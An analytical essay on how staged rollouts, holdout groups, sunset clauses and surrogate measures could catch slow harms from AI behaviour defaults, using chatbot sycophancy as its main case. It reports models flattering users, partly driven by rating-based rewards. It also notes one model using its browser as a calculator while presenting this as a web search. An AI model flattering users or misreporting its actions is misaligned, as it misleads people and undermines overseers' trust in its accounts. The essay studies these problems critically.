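# Provisional authorization, sunset clauses and staged rollout as feedback loops for the values built into AI

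## What a feedback loop needs and where AI value choices break it

Drug regulators, lawmakers and software companies often have to make decisions before anyone knows the effects, so each has found ways to act that it can later reverse. A regulator can grant a promising medicine provisional authorization, which allows its sale on condition that the maker finishes the trials. A legislature can include a sunset clause so that a law lapses on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. A software company can use a staged rollout, releasing a new version to perhaps one user in a hundred before the rest.

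Companies that build AI systems decide how much a chatbot flatters people, gives advice, refuses requests or takes sides in politics, and these decisions seem to call for similar caution. They affect hundreds of millions of people, and the effects may be slow, thinly spread and hard to undo. It is far from clear that tools made for medicines and statutes would reveal such effects early enough for anyone to reverse them.

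### How readily a chatbot agrees

A *value choice* is a decision about how an AI system should behave where people reasonably disagree, such as how readily a chatbot should agree with its user. Excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on questions about personal conduct, 11 models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of selected cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the community had answered yes in all of them.

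Not everybody would call that a fault. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Of these, 54.6% wanted to carry on with the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. People who preferred the challenging one also had a sensible reason, as they were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

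A value choice becomes a *behavior norm* when a company writes it down, or trains it in, as a rule or default. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It tells the model not to change the facts in an answer to suit the user's stated opinion, and to act as a "firm sounding board" when someone asks for criticism. In the October 2025 version, this instruction is a user-level default, so a user can switch it off by asking, whereas neither users nor developers can switch off root-level rules.

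A company that leaves value choices to users still makes some of them itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends a system in which models follow instructions from the company, developers and users, arguing that OpenAI would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But when a user gives no instruction, the company still decides how readily the chatbot agrees with them. OpenAI can also revise the Spec, as it did in October 2026 when it reorganized the document around five values. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, though it now includes a warning about models that optimize for "immediate approval".

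### Four steps and a deadline

A *feedback loop* is the path from a decision, through its observed effects, back to a changed decision. It has four steps. Somebody has to observe an effect, trace it to its cause, decide on a response, and reverse the choice. Each step takes time, and the sum is the *loop time*. The loop helps only if

observe + trace + decide + reverse < time until the effect becomes hard to undo.

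This timing condition is a way to compare tools, and no regulator uses it as a test. It assumes that the steps happen in sequence, and it sets the deadline at the moment the effect sets in, which may be long before anyone complains.

In an example with invented numbers, a company makes its chatbot more agreeable. Regular users begin to take their troubles to the chatbot instead of to friends, and 18 months after release the habit is hard to undo. Surveys first detect the change 12 months after release. Researchers need another 6 months to trace it to the chatbot and rule out other explanations. The company then takes 3 months to decide and 1 month to restore the old behavior. The loop time is 22 months, so the correction comes 4 months late.

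The table varies one thing at a time. All figures are invented and in months, and the deadline stays at 18.

| Change to the loop | Observe | Trace | Decide | Reverse | Loop time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| Instant decision and instant reversal | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Comparison group kept on the old version from day one | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| A warning measurement available at month 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
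| Small first group starts 6 months ahead, seen from everyone else's position | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

A company that can decide and reverse instantly still misses the deadline, because observing and tracing take all 18 months. With a comparison group, the correction just meets the deadline. The warning measurement does best, if it predicts the drift. In the last row, the correction reaches most users in time, but the small first group still waits 22 months and bears the harm.

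The table cannot include the deadline, because in real cases nobody knows it when the company releases the change, and sometimes not even afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose longest experiment ran for three weeks, leave open whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. The condition is therefore better for ranking tools by how much time they save than for certifying that any loop is fast enough.

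### Where the loop breaks

Some mistakes show up quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Users could see the flattery in the model's replies, and the company withdrew the update within days, as Peters reported for The Verge. Slow effects give no such signal, so the feedback loop stalls at its first step.

The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is about the best evidence there is on a slow effect of agreeableness. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and had the chatbot groups discuss personal dilemmas in 12 sessions. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. The satisfaction measure was exploratory.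 The effect may be smaller in ordinary chat, because the experiment used dilemmas chosen so that validation could do damage, and it may be larger with longer use.

Even this evidence was late, because the team ran its experiments between January and April 2026 on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The delay does little harm to the result, since the researchers instructed the model how much to agree. But an equally late audit of a company's real default would describe a product that most people had stopped using.

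Small effects mainly break the second step. No individual could notice a drop of 0.19 points or trace it to a chatbot. By the standard formula, researchers need roughly 400 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Once a company has moved every user to the new default, it has no comparison group, and a small decline in how people feel about their friends could have many causes.

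Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a feedback loop on sycophancy in the spring of 2026. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April and picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then wrote training scenarios modeled on the exchanges in which Claude tended to give way, and the next model, Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy on relationship questions. By the dates in the post, the cycle took about two months.

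That is fast, but it tracked the effect on the chatbot's replies. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show what people did afterwards, and that, without a comparison, it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its models against the Spec. These also check whether a model follows the norm, which it could do perfectly while the norm itself did harm.

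Companies get quick signals from users, but those signals can reward sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also rated its answers as higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A company that trains on ratings and return visits therefore has a working feedback loop that pushes its model toward more agreement, and Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct this.

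There is some evidence that users like sycophancy only up to a point. The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) included a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the ordinary one, and participants, if anything, liked it less. The paper suggests that companies may already have tuned their models to the level users prefer. If so, sycophancy would not keep increasing, but the level people enjoy may not be the level that is good for them. Asking people directly what they want does not settle what is good for them either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) draws on a survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote, in their own words, how an AI model should behave. Their answers averaged 40 words, and the paper treats them as "top of mind" preferences.

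Disagreement about whether a result is bad slows the third step. Everyone can agree that a drug meant to prevent premature births has failed if it doesn't prevent them. But if people grow less satisfied with their friends because a chatbot understands them better, some will call that damage and others will say that their friends should listen more. Even excellent measurements wouldn't settle that argument, and time passes while people have it.

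The last step fails when effects are irreversible. A company can restore an earlier version of its software in a day, but that does not undo the newer version's effects on users' lives. Cheng and colleagues also read letters that participants wrote to the other person in a quarrel. Among those who had received non-sycophantic replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. The letters were written for an experiment, and some concerned imagined quarrels, so they show an inclination rather than actual damage to friendships. But if the inclination carries over to real quarrels, restoring the old model months later does not undo someone's failure to apologize. Changing the product also gets harder with time because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, constituencies form around a technology "with interests in its continuance".

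David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. People can't foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes his description.

### Which tool repairs which step

- Staged rollout means releasing a change to a small group first and widening access in steps. It lets observation run ahead of most people's exposure, and it makes tracing easier if the company also keeps a *holdout group*, people who deliberately stay on the old version for comparison.
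- An *early indicator* is any measurement available soon after a change that may say something about later effects. It becomes a *surrogate* when somebody uses it in place of the late outcome to make a decision, which shortens observation at the risk of observing the wrong thing.
- Provisional authorization gives permission on incomplete evidence and obliges the holder to complete a *confirmatory study*. It is meant to keep observing and tracing going after sales begin, though the study can drag on, as it did for Makena, a drug against premature birth that stayed on the US market for twelve years.
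- *Post-market monitoring* collects evidence of a product's effects after release. It serves observation, above all of harms too rare or too late for any trial to catch.
- A sunset clause forces a decision by a set date and makes reversal the result if nobody acts. A *review clause* forces only an evaluation, and the rule stays in place whatever the evaluators find.
- *Experimental legislation* is a temporary law or exemption that applies to some people or places, so that lawmakers can learn from the result. The people and places outside it make tracing possible, much as a holdout group does for a company.
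- *Adaptive management* comes from the care of poorly understood natural systems, where managers treat each action as a test and adjust to what monitoring shows. Some plans include a *trigger*, a measured threshold that obliges a stated response, so that people have the argument about what to do before the bad news arrives.
- *Rollback* returns users to an earlier version of a system. It shortens the last step for the software only.

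### The behavior and the rule about it

These tools can act on the behavior of an AI system, which companies mostly set, or on the public rules about that behavior, which governments set. For example, OpenAI writes its Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Suppose a legislature forbids chatbots to flatter children and gives the law a five-year sunset. When the law expires, each chatbot keeps its default until its company changes it, and the company may now make it more flattering. A sunset could instead apply to the behavior, so that the chatbot returns to an earlier default on a fixed date unless someone renews the new one. A company could adopt this voluntarily, and a law could require it.

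The two loops also run at different speeds. A company can change a default quickly but usually has no duty to look for slow harm, while a government can impose that duty but is slow to change its own rules. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review, points out that lawmakers can amend a rule once they know more, so they have more than one chance to regulate AI. It concedes that institutions tend to prefer stability and that rules often outlast the evidence for them. It opens with an unusually fast revision. In the autumn of 2025, the European Commission announced that it would revise the EU's AI Act, which had not yet fully come into force. Commentators attributed the decision to pressure from the Trump administration, so the revision was not a response to observed effects of the Act, as it would be in a feedback loop.

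A law can also lengthen the company's feedback loop. If a statute sets a limit on how agreeable a chatbot may be and the limit turns out to be wrong, the company can no longer correct it in a day and has to wait for the legislature. The legislature cannot judge the statute until somebody has observed how agreeableness affects people. If that takes five years and the law expires after three, legislators will vote on renewal knowing little more than they did when they passed it.

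## Staged rollout

Staged rollouts could provide some of the evidence that legislators lack when a sunset date arrives. Software companies have long used them, mostly to catch crashes and bugs. A crash shows up within minutes in a group of a few thousand users, but a change in how people treat their friends could take months to appear in a group of any size.

### The steps of a rollout

Suppose a company has retrained its chatbot to be warmer. The rollout starts with *internal testing*, before any customer uses the new version. Staff run the model on fixed sets of prompts, which the industry calls offline evaluations, and some of them also talk to it for a while. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company calls these conversations "vibe checks".

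OpenAI has since added an internal test that uses real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent chats from users who allow such use, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automatic graders then count the undesirable replies. If a behavior really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with the typical error would be 15 or about 7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, examines behaviors whose frequency later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older test prompts. Some forecasts were far off. The team expected one kind of cheating, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents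 this as a web search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the released model did it 35.2 times. The team attributed most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

The method replays one reply at a time, with the user's side of the conversation already fixed. It can show that a new model flatters more, but like Anthropic's transcripts, it can't show how the flattery affects people.

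The company next runs a small *A/B test*, assigning a random few percent of users to the new version and comparing them with the rest. Because the assignment is random, the company can conclude that the change caused any difference too large to be luck. If the results are good, it widens access, perhaps to 10% of users, then 50%, then everyone.

A staged rollout stops providing a comparison once the last user moves to the new model, unless the company keeps a holdout group. Holdout groups are harder to run for a chatbot than for a web page. If 1% of users keep last year's model for two years, their chatbot will differ from everyone else's in knowledge, speed and skill as well as in how much it agrees with them. A cleaner design would give the holdout group each new model and fix only its agreeableness at the old level. Even then, some members would use a rival's chatbot, which would make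 the comparison less reliable.

The company also needs a *stopping rule*, ideally written before the test begins, that sets what to measure, what level halts the rollout, and when to check the results. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team checks five times at the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference at some point even when none exists. Using a 1% level for each of the five checks keeps the total chance at 5% or less. That strictness suits a company trying to prove an improvement, but one monitoring for harm can reasonably accept more false alarms, since a needless pause of a few weeks usually does less damage than missing a real harm.

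### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

The best-known early example in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, attributes this to fear of misuse, such as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

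In August, OpenAI said it was "plausible" that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, would change its release plan. This was much looser than a stopping rule. The company found minimal evidence of misuse and released the full model. Other developers had published larger models by the final stage, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

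Because OpenAI published the model files themselves, it could delay the next larger version but could not withdraw one it had already released. Even a delay can fail. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company first offered access through its own servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which describes the leak, finds no standard length for a stage and notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

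In 2026 the leading companies release their most powerful models in stages, mainly according to how far they trust the user. Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, each of whom the US government had approved by name. The Commerce Department cleared a wide release in July, after further government tests. OpenAI delayed parts of the GPT-6 Astra release while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In September it released the model to a limited set of organizations first and promised it to paying users "over the coming days" (*GPT-6 Astra*).

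According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security and life-science organizations can use that model, while everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky tasks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic first previewed models of this class, it made wider access depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards.

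This kind of staging makes sense for dangerous capabilities, where a few skilled people could do great harm quickly, but it is a poor fit for value choices. Vetted security teams are not a random sample of the public, and their use of a model would not show how a lonely teenager responds to a warmer chatbot. The first users also get access only days or weeks before the last.

### How many users a stage needs

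A rollout stage may pass without any adverse events. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a simple way to interpret such a result. If none of n people suffers an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The bound comes from the chance of seeing no events, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

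A company that watches 10,000 users for some harm and sees none can rule out rates above about 1 in 3,300. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a rate of 1 in 3,300 would mean harm to about 150,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the company would have noticed the harm, which is reasonable for a death in surgery but doubtful when a user stops calling a friend.

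Most harms already occur at some rate before the change, and then the company has to detect a rise. Take a harmful pattern that appears in 1 conversation in 1,300, a rate whose source comes up under early indicators below, and suppose that the new version raises it to 1 in 1,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, the company needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

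conversations in each arm of the test, which comes to roughly 260,000. In that many conversations, the old version would produce about 200 bad ones and the new version about 260. Luck alone makes the gap between two such counts vary by about 21, the square root of 460. A gap of 60 is 2.8 times as large, which is just what the formula asks for.

In practice the test needs more conversations than this. The formula treats conversations as independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes 10 conversations with a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many, or about 500,000 per arm. That is too many for people to read, so an automatic grader has to find the bad ones, and graders make mistakes. If a grader catches every bad conversation but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, the requirement roughly doubles to 550,000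 even with independent conversations, because the false flags add noise to both arms.

A large company could easily collect this many chats, but an outside researcher would struggle to. One ChatGPT user in a thousand, chatting once, would supply the basic 260,000 for both arms. Replaying old chats would not replace the test, because the typical forecast error in OpenAI's simulation, a factor of 1.5, is larger than the 1.3-fold rise the test is meant to detect. When OpenAI used a public collection of 100,000 chats that outside auditors could use, the error averaged a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with the company's own recent data.

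### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a staged rollout at an AI company, involving OpenAI's GPT-4o, was not caused by the number of users. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024. It trained them partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals measured qualities such as correctness, safety, fit with the Model Spec and whether users liked the reply.

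For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes meant to improve how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

During the update's review, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers worried about its tone and style, and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the evaluations and A/B test despite the testers' concerns, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

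The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to soften the behavior. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. Users have grown attached to some other withdrawn models, but they had little time to do so with this update.

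The feedback loop took about five days, which is very fast. But OpenAI released the new version to all its users within one or two days, before it recognized the fault, so the stages protected almost nobody.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the new version, and Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that people tend to like sycophancy. A test ten times larger would have measured that approval more precisely and made the case for launching look stronger. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and then used them, among other measurements, to judge it, so both the training and the test favored sycophancy.

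The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. This is easier to see in hindsight, because the testers had only a vague feeling and differed in what worried them. A company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. A specific check for sycophancy would have turned that feeling into a result that could block a launch.

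OpenAI has added such a check. It also promised to block launches over a model's behavior even when A/B results look good, and to let volunteers try some versions early. Volunteers are probably keener on the product than the average user, so their feedback can warn of problems but can't provide a fair comparison. In its first statement, OpenAI also said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better measure but takes longer to assess.

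All of this is OpenAI's own account, and it contains no figures from the A/B test. Outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version, or whether another measurement in the same data would have exposed the fault.

### Why more users do not shorten a two-year delay

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days. Suppose instead that a warmer chatbot makes people lonelier, but only after two years of regular use. Six months after launch, a company that compares a thousand users with a thousand others will find no difference. If it compares 50 million with 50 million, it will still find no difference and be more confident in that result. A larger sample reduces noise, but the effect has not happened yet.

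A larger sample helps more if the effect builds up gradually. The sample a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. Detecting the 0.19-point gap in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found takes about 400 people per group. If a gap of that size built up evenly over two years, it would be an eighth as large after three months, and a test would need 64 times as many people, or about 26,000 per group. A large company could run that test, but it still would not know whether the gap was going to grow, level off or reverse, which depends on how short-run results relate to long-run ones.

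Staging can also give the first group a head start, but this protects other people only if it is longer than the delay before an effect appears. For an effect that takes two years, the company would have to hold back the general launch for more than two years, to leave time to trace the cause and decide what to do. AI companies replace their models far faster than that. Williams and colleagues cover four successive deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. At that pace, the company would have released about a dozen newer versions before the first group's result came in.

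A long-running holdout group is more practical because only its members wait. The other 99% of users would still experience the two-year effect, but tracing it would take less time.

### Rollouts that served as experiments

Governments have occasionally accepted a long gap between stages. In 1997 Mexico started Progresa, a program that paid poor rural families if their children attended school and the family went to health checks. The government could not reach every village at once. For the evaluation, it randomly chose 320 of 506 communities to start in the spring of 1998, while the other 186 waited until about the end of 1999. Researchers could compare the two groups for about 18 months. School enrollment rose more in the villages that started early, especially among girls of secondary-school age, and the evidence helped the program survive a change of government in 2000.

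The waiting villages were a holdout group with an end date. Their wait was easier to defend because there wasn't enough money or staff to enroll every village at once. A company that could switch all its users over immediately would find it harder to justify making some cities wait a year and a half. Once the late villages joined on that date, researchers could still compare people who had started early with people who had started later, but not with people who had never received the money.

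Facebook's early growth followed a similar pattern, though nobody meant it as an experiment. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004, added other colleges in steps, and admitted the general public in September 2006. The company expanded slowly because it had few servers, wanted to seem exclusive, and wanted new users to find people they already knew. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) dated Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, and matched the dates to more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health.

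Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average distress rises from 50 to 54 at colleges that have just received Facebook, and from 48 to 50 over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. The estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2. This removes fixed differences between the colleges and the effects of national events that affect them all alike. The method assumes that without Facebook, distress would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That was not obvious here, since more selective colleges received Facebook first and students at the early colleges already had worse mental health. The researchers looked for diverging trends before Facebook arrived and repeated the analysis with several other methods, which gave similar results.

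They found that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. They estimate that this corresponds to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. If anything, the effect grew with exposure over the two and a half years they could follow.

The study by Braghieri and colleagues came out in 2022, 16 years after Facebook had opened to everyone, but its last survey answers date from the spring of 2008. Most of that delay came from the analysis rather than from waiting for the effect to appear. If somebody had planned the comparison in 2004, a first answer might have been ready within two or three years. The data would have had to be collected quickly, because the vast majority of US colleges had Facebook by the end of 2005, which left hardly anyone to compare with. Facebook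 had also changed by 2022, and Braghieri and colleagues caution that their estimates can't show the effects of features added later.

The study worked because outsiders could find out when each college got access, and because students were already answering the same survey questions every semester or so. Neither condition holds for chatbots' behavior. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, though it has since promised to announce small changes too. It also moved everybody to the new version within two days, so researchers have no staggered dates to use.

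### When the change reaches the holdout group

A comparison between individual users assumes that one person's chatbot does not affect anyone else. Statisticians call it *interference* when it does. Suppose two friends quarrel, and one has a new, more flattering chatbot while the other is in the holdout group. The chatbot tells the first friend he was right, so he never apologizes. Both lose a friend and report being less happy, so the two groups look alike and the comparison shows no harm.

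Suppose that using the new version lowers a person's satisfaction with friends by 3 points, and that living among people who use it lowers anyone's by another 5. In an early test with 1% of users, hardly anyone has friends on the new version, so the company measures a drop of 3. After the full launch, it compares its users, now down 8, with a 1% holdout group, now down 5, and again measures a drop of 3, although most people's satisfaction has fallen by 8. Interference can also make a change look better than it is. If a chatbot writes such good job applications that its users win jobs at the expense of the holdout group, the test will show a gain even if no more people are employed than before.

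Braghieri and colleagues compared whole colleges with and without Facebook. Earlier experiments had paid scattered individuals to use social media less, but someone who leaves Facebook while all their friends stay on it is in a different position from a student at a college where nobody has it. About 85% of students at colleges with access had an account by September 2005, so the estimate includes the effects that students had on one another. The survey did not ask who used Facebook, so the study can't separate the effect on users from the effect on their classmates. The total effect is more useful for deciding whether to launch. Progresa's designers likewise assigned villages rather than families. This mattered because neighbors who did not qualify for the money also consumed more, partly through gifts and loans.

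An AI company could do something similar by changing a default in randomly chosen cities or campuses and surveying people there, including those who don't use the chatbot. Detecting an effect of 0.085 standard deviations would take about 2,200 people per arm if their answers were independent. But people in the same place resemble each other. With 500 people per campus and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the trial would need six times as many, or about 13,000 people on 26 campuses in each arm. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial that large, but it would have to keep the two sets of campuses on different versions until the effect had time to appear.

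Comparing campuses can't measure effects on a whole culture. If chatbots change how a country argues about politics, or how much praise people expect from one another, the change also reaches people who have never used one, through the news they read and the colleagues they talk to. Researchers could compare countries that received a default at different times, but there are few countries, they differ in many other ways, and a company usually changes its default in all of them at once. Researchers can then only compare a society with its own past, and the chatbot's default will be one of many things that have changed.

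## Surrogates for late outcomes

Even a well-designed comparison can't detect an effect before it appears. To learn sooner about a harm that takes two years, a company has to measure a surrogate, something that appears earlier and predicts the harm. Cancer researchers do this when they measure whether a drug shrinks tumors instead of waiting to see how long patients live, and regulators approve some cancer drugs on such evidence. The quality of a decision based on a surrogate depends on how well the surrogate predicts the late outcome.

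### Prentice's condition

A surrogate has to do more than predict the late outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reserved the word for a measure that lets researchers test whether a treatment affects the outcome by testing whether it affects the measure. This works if, once researchers know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells them nothing more about the outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome,

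P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Prentice wrote the condition for outcomes that can happen at any time, such as death:

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)).

λ is the death rate at time t among patients still alive, S(t) is the surrogate's history up to that time, and x is the treatment. The surrogate must also predict death to some degree, because otherwise a treatment could change the surrogate without affecting survival.

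In an invented example, a drug lowers blood pressure. Over some years, 8% of patients with high pressure and 4% of those with normal pressure have a heart attack, whether or not they take the drug, so the condition holds. If the drug moves 30 of every 100 patients from high to normal pressure, it prevents 30 × 0.04 = 1.2 heart attacks. If the drug also damages the heart, adding 2 percentage points of risk at any given pressure, the condition fails, because patients with the same pressure now face different risks depending on whether they take the drug. Blood pressure improves as before, but the drug causes 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 extra heart attacks per 100 patients.

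A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in trials of cholesterol drugs, which work by another route. By the same reasoning, a measure that works well for judging changes to a chatbot's speed might be useless for judging changes to how much it flatters users.

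The condition is also hard to meet. Prentice considered using a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that earlier screening made no further difference to survival among women with the diagnosis. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

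### Combining several early measures

A single measure rarely captures every route by which a treatment works, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use two sets of data. The experiment records who received the treatment and the early measures, but ends too soon to record the late outcome. An older dataset records the early measures and the late outcome, but not the treatment. From the older data, researchers work out the average late outcome for people with given early measures s and background characteristics x:

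μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

This prediction is the *surrogate index*. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated group's average with the control group's. In the simplest version, the predicted late effect is the effect on each early measure multiplied by that measure's weight in the older data, added up over all the measures. The result equals the true effect under three assumptions:

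- **Random assignment:** Chance decides who receives the treatment. It is enough if, among people with the same recorded background, nothing that affects the outcomes also influences who gets it.
- **Full mediation:** The early measures capture the whole effect on the late outcome. This is Prentice's condition applied to several measures at once.
- **Comparability:** People with the same early measures and background go on to have the same late outcomes, on average, in the experiment as in the older data.

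A company can guarantee the first condition by assigning the treatment at random. It cannot use the two datasets to check whether the other conditions hold, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

A hypothetical change to a chatbot raises weekly return visits by 2 points and cuts contact with friends by 1 point. In older data, each additional point of return visits is associated with later loneliness that is 0.05 lower, and each additional point of contact with friends with later loneliness that is 0.20 lower.

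| Early measure | Effect of the change | Weight on later loneliness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly return visits | +2 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Contact with friends | −1 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Both together | | | +0.10 |

A company that measured only return visits would predict a fall in loneliness of 0.10 and launch the change. With both measures, it would predict a rise of 0.10. These figures assume that the two measures are unrelated in the older data. Otherwise, dropping the other measure would change the weight on return visits. Even two measures may not be enough. If the change also made users calmer, and this lowered later loneliness by 0.15, the overall effect would be a fall of 0.05.

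Measurement error causes a milder problem. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) shows that random noise in the early measures shrinks the predicted effect toward zero. With one measure that is half signal and half noise, the index recovers half of the true effect. With nine such measures it recovers 90%, as long as their errors are independent. A company looking for harm would therefore tend to underestimate it, and adding more measures of the same thing would reduce the error.

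### Testing the index on a job-training program

GAIN, a California program of the 1980s, helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, evaluators randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had quarterly employment records for the next nine years. Over that time, the program raised the share of people with a job by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

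To test the index, Athey and colleagues set this result aside. They used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older dataset, ignoring who had received the program there. They predicted Riverside's nine-year effect from its first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, the average effect up to that point. The figures below are in percentage points, and the true effect is 6.4.

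| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate was far too high for years, because the program's effect started large and then faded. The index was close to the true effect after eighteen months, which cut the wait from nine years but is still a long time by the standards of AI companies.

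The index can also give a precise but wrong estimate, as it did after one quarter (1.1 points, with a standard error of only 0.3). Athey and colleagues already had the nine-year result, so they could tell that six quarters were enough and one was not. They suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results, for later studies of similar programs to reuse.

The match at six quarters was also partly luck. By then full mediation passed its test, but comparability failed. The employment rate in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same early records. When Athey and colleagues dropped the assumption of full mediation, the data were consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. When they dropped comparability instead, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. In both cases the early data alone could not show whether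 the program helped or hurt.

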